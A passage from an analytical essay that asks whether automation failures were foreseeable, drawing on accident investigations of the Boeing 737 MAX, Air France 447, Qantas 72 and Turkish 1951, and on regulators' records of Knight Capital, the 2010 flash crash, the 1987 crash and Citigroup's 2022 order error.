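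Even with this rule, one such document is enough to show that people foresaw a mechanism, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody has released it. In 2011, for example, the abstract of Perrow's *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents* called the accident an "unpredictable, cascading disaster" of the normal sort. In 2012 the plant's operator admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and Perrow withdrew the label. An apparent surprise is therefore stronger evidence that nobody foresaw a failure when investigators could compel the company to hand over its files, as they often can after an air crash, than when the account comes from the company itself.

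## Accident investigations of flight-control automation

Air crashes leave unusually good records of who knew what. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gathered an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the airlines and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The fullest account of that material is the committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which strongly condemns Boeing and the FAA and calls one engineer's concern "remarkably prophetic". But it also quotes and dates the documents, so readers can check how much the engineers predicted.

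### How one sensor could push the nose down

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 as an update of an older 737, with larger engines. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount these engines further forward and higher. When the nose was already high, their thrust tended to lift it further. That raised the risk of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also slackened as the pilot pulled, although FAA rules require a smooth force. Boeing tried fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

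MCAS had one job, which was to bring the nose down when it rose too far. It relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The MAX has a sensor for this on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them per flight, alternating between left and right. In both crashes the sensor in use failed, with this result:

1. The sensor gave a false high reading, as if the nose were pointing too steeply upwards.
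2. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down for up to 10 seconds.
3. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could start again, because the reading was still high.
5. The cycle continued unless the crew cut power to the stabilizer with a separate pair of switches.

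MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes on Lion Air flight 610 before the aircraft hit the Java Sea on 29 October 2018. It activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations without correction, the control column became too heavy to move.

MCAS had become more powerful late in its development. The original version worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its earlier analysis of what single and multiple failures could do. A few hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission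 to remove MCAS from the flight manual, and the FAA agreed. The House Committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign. Most MAX pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version uses at least two sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation and has less power, and a pilot can stop it by pulling back on the stick. The FAA also knew before it certified the MAX that angle-of-attack sensors were fragile. After the crashes, CNN found at least 216 reports in an FAA database, going back to 2004, of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment had damaged the sensors on US aircraft.

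### What Boeing's engineers wrote

The earliest relevant document is an email of 1 November 2012, almost six years before the Lion Air crash. Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the stabilizer without cause during a tight turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The engineer who wrote the email asked whether trained pilots would respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, assuming that some would not.

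FAA guidance holds that no single component's failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have made the use of one sensor hard to defend. Boeing chose the lower rating of "hazardous", reasoning that pilots had the training to recognise a runaway stabilizer and would work as a team. Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents, but it has found no record of sending any of them to the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he learned of the result only while preparing for his interview with committee staff in 2020.

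On 17 December 2015, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to one faulty angle-of-attack sensor, or whether the software checked the reading first. The engineer was also an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf.

The subject came up again the following summer. On 13 June 2016 a test pilot flying a slow manoeuvre found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer. Over the next nine days Boeing's engineers discussed the problem:

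- On 15 June one of them asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that in that case "MCAS shuts down immediately", which was wrong.
- On 16 June another engineer asked whether the test pilot's difficulty was a safety issue. The reply, on 20 June, was that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning that the stabilizer would end up far from the right position.
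- On 22 June a meeting considered a sensor that failed high and set off MCAS. According to the minutes, other systems would also react to the failure, MCAS was "small in comparison", and there was "No need to redesign".

### Whether a question is a prediction

Boeing told the House Committee that its engineers and pilots had considered whether a faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly, and had concluded that crews could manage this with well-understood techniques. They expected repeated activation to look like a runaway stabilizer, an emergency that pilots train for. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would deal with a runaway stabilizer within four seconds.

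Two later reviews undermined this reasoning. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries found no studies to support the FAA's figures for reaction times. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested MCAS activating by mistake, but without the alarms that a failed sensor also sets off. On the accident flights, these included a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

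The emails are weaker evidence than the committee's staff suggest, because asking a question is not the same as predicting a failure. The engineer who wrote in December 2015 didn't know whether the software checked its sensor, and could have sent the same email if it had. Engineers on a new airliner presumably ask many such questions, and investigators read the files on MCAS because MCAS had failed. Nobody has counted similar questions about parts of the MAX that caused no problems.

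Some of the documents also describe problems that differ from those in the accidents. The 2012 test concerned a slow response to a single stabilizer movement, whereas the Lion Air crew repeatedly resisted MCAS for minutes. The staff's account of the June 2016 flight mentions no faulty sensor, so the test pilot's complaint seems to have been about MCAS in normal operation.

Boeing's own defence is better evidence of foresight than any of the questions. Boeing says its experts discussed a faulty sensor activating MCAS repeatedly, and the emails of June 2016 support this. If so, they described the fault on this aircraft 28 months before the first crash and, in the report's terms, foresaw it in the instance. They also predicted that the crew would cope.

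Boeing could have tested that prediction by putting pilots in a simulator with the redesigned MCAS, a false high reading and all the alarms that go with it. It had a suitable simulator and had scheduled sessions there for June 2016 to try out the new software. But Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had identified false sensor data as a possible failure and had not analysed it, "per Engineering judgment". A simulator test might not have exposed the danger, because test pilots might have coped better than airline pilots. However, one of Boeing's two pilots had already reacted too slowly in 2012, with the weaker version of MCAS and without the extra alarms. The crew's failure therefore counts as foreseeable.

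### The FAA's forecast of 3 December 2018

Before the second crash, the FAA had publicly described its cause. In an emergency directive of 7 November 2018, the agency told operators of the MAX that a false high reading from one sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands, leading to "possible impact with terrain". It told pilots to follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The FAA had deleted the name MCAS from the draft, and later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency.

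The FAA then estimated how many more crashes to expect, using the standard method in its *TARAM Handbook* for calculating the risk from a safety problem in aircraft already in service. The estimate, dated 3 December, was 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing left MCAS as it was. The House Committee puts the life of the fleet at 30 years and the expected deaths at more than 2,900. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the life of the fleet at about 45 years.

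This is a rare case of a forecast with a number attached, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash came 97 days later. Taking 45 years, the forecast implies a rate of

15.4 / (4,800 × 45) ≈ 0.000071 fatal accidents per aircraft per year

By March 2019 there were 387 MAX aircraft in the world. Over 97 days they would accumulate

387 × 97 / 365 ≈ 103 aircraft-years

Multiplying the two gives 0.0073 expected accidents, so the chance of at least one was

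1 − e^(−0.0073) ≈ 0.7%

or about 1 in 137. A life of 30 years raises it to 1.1%, or 1 in 91. The calculation assumes that every aircraft carries the same constant risk and that all 4,800 fly for the whole period. It also uses the size of the fleet in March throughout, although Boeing delivered nearly 150 of those aircraft between the two crashes, so the true figure is a little lower.

The 97-day period is chosen in hindsight, because it ends with the crash. The FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly until Boeing had new software, expected by July 2019. With the same fleet, the chance of a crash in the 240 days to the end of that month comes to 1.8% to 2.7%. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes the forecast as one crash every two or three years, but that is an average over the life of the fleet, and Boeing had yet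 to build most of those aircraft. Applying that rate to the 97 days would give 9% to 13%, more than ten times too high.

By the FAA's figures, the second crash was roughly a one-in-a-hundred event. The forecast was probably too low, although the crash may have been very bad luck. The analysts assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. By then, investigators knew of two airline flights on which a false reading had activated MCAS. The crew of the first landed safely, but the crew of the second, Lion Air 610 on the same aircraft, failed to respond correctly.

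If crashes rise in proportion to the share of crews who fail, a failure rate of one in two multiplies the forecast by 50 and raises the chance of a crash within the 97 days to between 31% and 42%. Two flights are far too few to establish a rate, and the directive should have made later crews better prepared. But even a failure rate of one in ten would have put the chance of a crash at 7% to 10%. The FAA also did not have Boeing's simulator result, in which one of two pilots had been too slow.

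The FAA let the MAX keep flying. The agency's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, later said that he did not know the details of the analysis and that the agency relied on pilots as part of the system. At a briefing for two members of Congress on 14 February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off", although the agency's analysts expected 15 more crashes. FlightGlobal reports that the analysis was not public until the committee released it on 11 December 2019. HSToday reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's response was in line with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident. That process therefore allowed the agency to predict a series of fatal crashes and keep the aircraft in service.

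Boeing's forecast of the repair time was also wrong. On 27 November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines' pilots that new software might take about six weeks. The aircraft was still grounded in September 2020. That month, according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for 'Horrific Culmination' of Failures* (2020), Boeing said the revised design had taken more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing and 1,300 test flights.

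### Turkish Airlines 1951

Nearly ten years before Lion Air 610, another 737 had crashed after its automation acted on a false reading from one sensor. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam when the reading from its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, jumped from 1,950 feet to −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot was still following the descent path to the runway and raised the nose to stay on it. With its engines idling, the aircraft slowed until it stalled and crashed, killing nine people.

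The right altimeter was correct throughout, but the autothrottle kept using the left one because it classed its own reading as valid. In a human-factors study of the crash, Dekker (2023) points out that the cockpit gave no warning of the fault, and that no display clearly distinguished the landing mode that the autothrottle had entered. The crew had noticed trouble with the left altimeter earlier in the descent, but according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, neither their manuals nor their training explained how it could affect the autothrottle. The crew also made mistakes. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that they continued the approach despite several signs that they should abandon it, after air traffic control had brought them in high and close to the runway.

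The aircraft's altimeter had malfunctioned twice before the crash, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*. Boeing already had a written procedure that advised against using the autopilot and autothrottle for approach and landing with a faulty radio altimeter. Airlines had also told Boeing that the autothrottle sometimes entered its landing mode too early, and Boeing had judged that crews would notice and take over.

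The crash involved a different sensor and different software from the MAX crashes, so it was not a precursor of them, but the aircraft had similar designs. Both had a second, working sensor, but the automation acted on the faulty one, and Boeing relied on the crew to step in. Anyone at Boeing who remembered the Amsterdam crash had reason to question that reliance when MCAS came up for review in 2012. A 2020 *New York Times* investigation, which Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951* summarises, claimed that the Dutch investigators left out or played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and US officials. If so, the official report understated the point that would have been most useful to the MAX's designers.

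### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. In its final report, published in 2012, France's air accident investigator, the BEA, found that ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their normal protection against stalling. The readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up and the aircraft was climbing. It stalled and fell for more than three minutes, and the crew never recognised the stall.

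The icing problem was known before the crash. Airbus identified some 30 earlier cases on A330s and similar A340s, most of them from 2008 onwards. In March 2009 Europe's aviation regulator considered the problem and decided not to make airlines replace the probes. Air France decided in late April to replace them, and its first new probes arrived six days before the crash, but the aircraft that crashed still had the old ones.

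The earlier cases gave good warning of the fault in the probes, but they were weak evidence for the safety analysis's assumption that pilots would recognise false airspeed readings and follow the procedure for them. Crews had kept control in every case, which seemed to support the assumption. But by the 3/*n* rule for failure-free testing, 30 cases without a crash still allow a crash rate as high as one in ten. The BEA also found that few of the crews it studied had followed the procedure, so their safe landings were little evidence of whether it would work.

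### Qantas 72

Qantas flight 72, another A330, was cruising from Singapore towards Perth on 7 October 2008 when it twice pitched sharply nose-down without a command from the pilots. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many when they hit the ceiling. The crew regained control and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

Unlike MCAS, the A330's flight-control software compared three angle-of-attack readings. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained in its 2011 final report how the software could still act on a false one. The software normally used the average of two readings. If either differed too much from the median of the three, it used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single brief spike, but on this flight one of the three units supplying the data was sending repeated spikes. When a second spike occurred 1.2 seconds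 after the first, just as the software stopped using the old average, it accepted the false reading and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall.

The investigators found no sign that anyone had known about the flaw beforehand. Airbus carried out design reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations when it developed the system in the early 1990s, but none of them exposed the flaw. The same unit had produced similar spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006, without affecting its flight path. The flaw is known to have made an aircraft pitch down only once in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, so no affordable amount of ordinary test flying would have found it.

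This accident comes closest of all of them to Perrow's idea of a normal accident. The spikes alone would have been a nuisance, and the gap in the software was harmless as long as no unit produced spikes with that spacing. An engineer who knew about the 1.2-second hold could have exposed the problem by simulating a second spike at the moment the hold ended, but that test is much easier to think of now. In the early 1990s nobody knew that the units could fail in this way, and designers could have written a similar test for any number of other patterns that never occurred. It is hard to call the failure foreseeable before 2006. After that, to foresee it, someone would have had to connect a minor fault in one unit with a detail of another computer's software.

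### Grading the fault and the crew separately

The most consistent pattern in the record is that people foresaw the technical fault much better than they foresaw how the crew would respond. A single grade for each accident would hide this difference. The table treats the two MAX crashes separately because the first changed what people knew.

| Accident | Fault in the automation | Crew's failure to recover | Main evidence from before the accident |
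|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 (2008) | In kind at most | Did not occur | No warning found |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 (2009) | In the instance | In kind | Boeing's procedure for faulty altimeters |
| Air France 447 (2009) | In the instance | In kind | Some 30 icing events; decision to replace probes, 5 weeks ahead |
| 737 MAX, Lion Air (2018) | In the instance | Raised as a possibility and dismissed | Boeing emails and minutes, 28 months ahead |
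| 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines (2019) | In the instance | In the instance, with a numerical forecast | FAA directive, 4 months ahead; risk analysis, 97 days ahead |

"In kind" in the third column is based on Bainbridge's 1983 warning that people who supervise reliable automation will be badly prepared when it fails. She was right, but her warning applied to every automated cockpit, including the great majority that never crashed, so Boeing and Airbus could not have used it to decide which faults to repair first.

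The makers' own predictions about how crews would respond were more specific and did more damage. Engineers rate a fault by its likely consequences, which depend on what the pilots do. If the engineers assume that pilots will respond quickly and correctly, they may give a moderate rating to a fault that could destroy the aircraft, and so require fewer safeguards and less testing. Later reviewers can easily miss this assumption because they read the rating without the reasoning behind it. Teal approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

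## Regulators' records of trading algorithm failures

Trading firms count on people to step in when a program fails, much as Boeing counted on pilots to correct a fault within seconds. But a trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first warning. Less is publicly known about these failures than about air crashes, because financial regulators usually publish a settlement or a report rather than a firm's internal emails.

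### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a broker, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the cause in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

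The software was an order router. It took a customer's order, which Knight called the parent, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was complete. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares bought or sold so far and stop the router when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent was complete.

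The fault did no harm for seven years, because nothing switched Power Peg on. In July 2012, Knight prepared to join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. The flag now started the new program on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

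When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and Power Peg began to trade. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. One remedy they tried was to undo the latest change, a natural response to a software fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse. The old code was still on those servers and incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started there too.

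In all, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and made about 4 million trades, or

4,000,000 / 212 ≈ 18,900 trades per order

at an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own. It had also moved prices against itself. In 37 stocks Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

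Like the Patriot's clock error, the moved counter became dangerous only when somebody made a later change in some places and not in others.

### What the SEC and Knight had foreseen

Two and a half years earlier, the SEC had published a sketch of this failure. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a proposed rule that appeared in January of that year, describes an algorithm that malfunctions and keeps repeating its orders. At 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, a two-minute delay in noticing would produce

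1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

of unintended orders. At that rate, 45 minutes would produce 2.7 million orders, which is not far from Knight's 4 million trades.

The SEC had precedents to draw on. Carol Clark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago collected several in the bank's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (March 2010). In 2003 a US trading firm became insolvent in 16 seconds after an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on, and the firm took 47 minutes to find out. In 2007 a trader at Credit Suisse changed an algorithm's settings and set off a loop that sent 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes. Clark also cites a September 2009 speech in which Robert Colby, a former SEC official, warned that hundreds of thousands of trades worth billions of dollars could take place in two minutes.

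Colby and the SEC were mainly worried about "naked access", in which a broker lets customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. But the final rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, also covered brokers' own trading. It required automatic checks to block orders that looked erroneous or exceeded a preset limit on the broker's capital before they reached the market. Its last requirements took effect on 30 November 2011, eight months before Knight's failure.

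The SEC therefore foresaw this kind of failure, including the last part of the mechanism, in which a program repeats its orders faster than people can react and nothing blocks them. There is no record that anyone foresaw the earlier part, which involved the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server. Preventing the loss hardly depended on foreseeing that part, because all of these orders had to pass through the router to reach the market. A check there that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones would have caught the surplus, whatever its cause.

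Knight had no such check. Before the rule took effect, its staff reviewed the firm's controls and decided that the controls complied. According to the SEC, the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and no one considered, in this review or later ones, what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy.

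Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks generated prices on a Monday morning using data left over from a weekend disaster recovery test. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding an item to a checklist. Whether this was a precursor depends on how one describes the cause. Leftover test data and leftover router code are different faults, and a thorough search for the first might not have turned up the second. But in both cases Knight sent out bad orders because nothing checked them first, and after the first accident it did not ask whether its other systems had the same gap.

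The last warning came that morning, when Knight's computers sent staff 97 automated emails between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". They were triggered by a separate group of orders, meant for trading before the opening, which the same installation mistake had affected. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff did not generally review them, and nobody acted on them. The SEC calls them an opportunity to fix the problem. The opportunity was better if such emails were unusual, but the SEC's order does not give the number staff received on a normal day.

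Knight's failure was foreseeable, even without reading the emails in hindsight. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the disabled counter, and a second technician's review could have caught the missed server in July 2012. Both were ordinary checks that didn't require knowing what would happen. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

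### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By regulators' account, the programs involved in the flash crash worked as designed, unlike the broken program in the Knight case. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down more than 4% from the day before, fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

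The official account is a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints its summary. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

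The trouble with the 9% rule is that heavy trading does not always mean that there are many willing buyers. Among the first to buy were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began to sell as well, and then to pass contracts rapidly among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. An algorithm following the rule would treat that trading as room for

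0.09 × 27,000 ≈ 2,400

further sales, twelve times what these traders had actually absorbed.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could check for bad data, and these pauses took buyers out of the market at the same time. The only bids left for some sell orders were "stub quotes", prices such as one cent that market makers post to satisfy a rule and do not expect anyone to accept.

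Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini trades from that day and the three days before it in *The Flash Crash* (2017), covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 of the accounts as high-frequency traders and measured, second by second, how these traders' holdings moved with prices. The relationship did not change when prices collapsed. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and together with slower market makers it never held more than 6,000. The fund's order was more than twelve times as large. So the firms had not changed how they traded during the crash, and a test of any one of their programs on an ordinary day would probably have shown nothing wrong.

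This study supports the joint report's account but is not independent of it, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the joint report drew on an early version of their paper.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, rejected the suggestion that the fund's order had caused the crash. It pointed out that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. The second point fits the official figures, in which the fund sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the low. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures make it hard to see the fund as the sole cause. Even a small share of sales, however, could have had a large effect once buyers had run out.

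Bart Yueshen and Albert Menkveld identify a different first breakdown, in the link between the price of the E-mini and that of a fund tracking the same index. Traders normally keep the two in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that this link failed shortly before the crash, and that the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were the first to collapse. On their analysis, the big seller was partly a victim and overpaid by between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. Yueshen adds that the true cause is still not understood.

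In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market. CME Group (2015) responded that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash, which is hard to reconcile with the joint report. Experts with access to every trade still disagree about the mechanism, so nobody can grade a forecast of it with much confidence. The grades below assume that the joint report is broadly right.

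### Warnings before the flash crash

Three documents from the first months of 2010 look like warnings. The closest to a warning is the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), dated 14 January, sixteen weeks before the crash. In a passage on systemic risk, the SEC asked whether many trading firms with similar strategies might lose money at the same time, fall into financial distress and cause large price swings. It also asked whether such firms provided liquidity in difficult conditions, and noted that the stock market had run smoothly during the 2008 financial crisis.

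The SEC was right to ask about similar programs acting together, but the sequence it described involved heavy losses and failing firms. On 6 May the firms cut their holdings or withdrew long before they were in danger of failing, so the SEC foresaw at most the general kind of failure. In the same document it also asked for comments on dark pools, small trades and the renting of space beside exchanges' computers, so a reader could not have told that this was the risk to worry about. Little came of the document. Flanagan (2014), in *Equity Market Structure Review Takes Shape*, quotes the SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar saying that the agency had "effectively abandoned" it.

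The market access proposal and Clark's letter match the Knight failure far more closely than the flash crash. Both describe a malfunctioning program, but the fund's algorithm in the flash crash had not malfunctioned. Clark also wrote that one program's wrong price could affect another program's strategy. On 6 May, many firms paused partly because they suspected such an error, but the prices were real. Clark did not estimate probabilities, and wrote that it was difficult to know whether larger errors of this sort would ever occur.

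The best evidence of foresight is the software safeguard that halted trading in the E-mini, which existed before the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that its purpose was to prevent a cascade. Many investors leave "stop" orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In a market with few buyers, each such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Someone at the exchange had foreseen this and built a check for it. A different chain of events triggered the safeguard during the crash, but it still worked because any cascade involves a rapid fall in price.

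The stock market had no matching safeguard for individual shares. The fall on 6 May was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breakers, which exchanges had introduced after the 1987 crash to halt trading. By 10 June the SEC had approved a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Much of the blame went to portfolio insurance, a rule that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses by holding fewer shares as prices fell. Computers worked out how much to sell, though people often placed the orders.

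One simple version works as follows. A fund worth $100 million wants never to fall below $80 million. The difference is its cushion, and the rule is to keep three times the cushion in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10% and then by another 10%, the fund trades like this (in millions of dollars):

| | Shares before trading | Cash before trading | Fund value | Cushion | Shares the rule allows | Shares to sell |
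|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| After a 10% fall | 54 | 40 | 94 | 14 | 42 | 12 |
| After another 10% fall | 37.8 | 52 | 89.8 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |

This protects one fund perfectly well, as long as others will buy its shares at close to the current price. If many funds follow the rule, their sales push prices down and the rule tells them all to sell again. Suppose that each 1% fall leads to sales that lower prices by a further *r*%. An initial fall of *d*% then grows to roughly

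d / (1 − r)

With *d* at 5%, the total fall is 10% if *r* is 0.5, and 25% if *r* is 0.8. If *r* reaches 1, selling keeps triggering more selling until the funds stop or other buyers arrive. A forecaster could describe this loop correctly and still not know whether to expect a dip or a crash, because that depends on how much money is invested under the rule and how many buyers are waiting.

Bruce Jacobs, then at the insurer Prudential, correctly described the loop in a memo dated January 1983, nearly five years before the crash. He warned that price movements would tend to snowball if many investors adopted the technique. The memo is slightly weaker evidence than a public document would be, because it was internal and Jacobs reproduced it in a 1999 book, after he had become the strategy's best-known critic.

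In *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (1987), the economist Sanford Grossman explained why the buyers might be missing. He compared portfolio insurance with a put option, a contract that pays out if prices fall. When investors buy put options, the options' price shows how much protection people want, and others can set money aside to buy shares cheaply after a fall. Portfolio insurance imitates the option by trading, so there is no such price, and potential buyers do not know how much selling a fall will set off. Grossman concluded that these sales would be harder for the market to absorb and that prices would swing more. He prepared the paper for a conference on 8 June 1987, nineteen weeks before the crash.

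In effect, Grossman predicted that nobody would know *r*. He publicly described how the failure would happen, including why the expected safeguard would not work. He did not give odds or a date, and his argument implies that he could not have.

SEC staff studied data on the role of index futures trading in the sharp fall in share prices on 11 and 12 September 1986. In March 1987 they reported that a change in investors' view of the economy had caused the fall. They thought index trading had passed this change on to share prices faster and might have made the decline happen over a shorter time. Their conclusion was reasonable for a modest drop, but it was a poor guide to what would happen once more funds had adopted the trading rule. The evidence was similar before Air France 447, when other airliners had lost their speed readings and landed safely.

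The presidential task force under Nicholas Brady, which reported in January 1988, found that the loop had operated. In the week before the crash, the market fell by about 10%. Under their models, insured funds should have sold at least $12 billion in response, but they had sold less than $4 billion by Friday's close. They began Monday with a large backlog of sales, and other traders knew about it.

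Economists still disagree about how much of the crash this explains. Jacobs blamed portfolio insurance, according to Burr's *Nobel Winning Strategy Criticized*, and also blamed related strategies for sharp falls in 1989 and 1991. Grossman was more doubtful about blaming computerised selling in general. Grossman's *Program Trading and Market Volatility* (1988) compared ten months of daily figures and found no relation between the amount of program trading and market volatility. However, daily figures reveal little about a loop that runs within hours, and a ten-month average can easily hide a single exceptional day.

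*Crash showed danger of 'insured' assets* (1997) describes a proposed remedy that followed directly from Grossman's argument. Under "sunshine trading", insured funds would announce their sales in advance so that buyers could prepare. The E-mini market still did not work this way in 2010. CME Group mentioned, in the fund's defence, that other traders had not known the total size of its order. Grossman had identified this problem 23 years earlier, but by 2010 buyers had far less time to appear because programs reacted in milliseconds and the market was tightly coupled.

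### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered 58 million as the number of units, which created an order worth $444 billion. The broker's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. In May 2024 the British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

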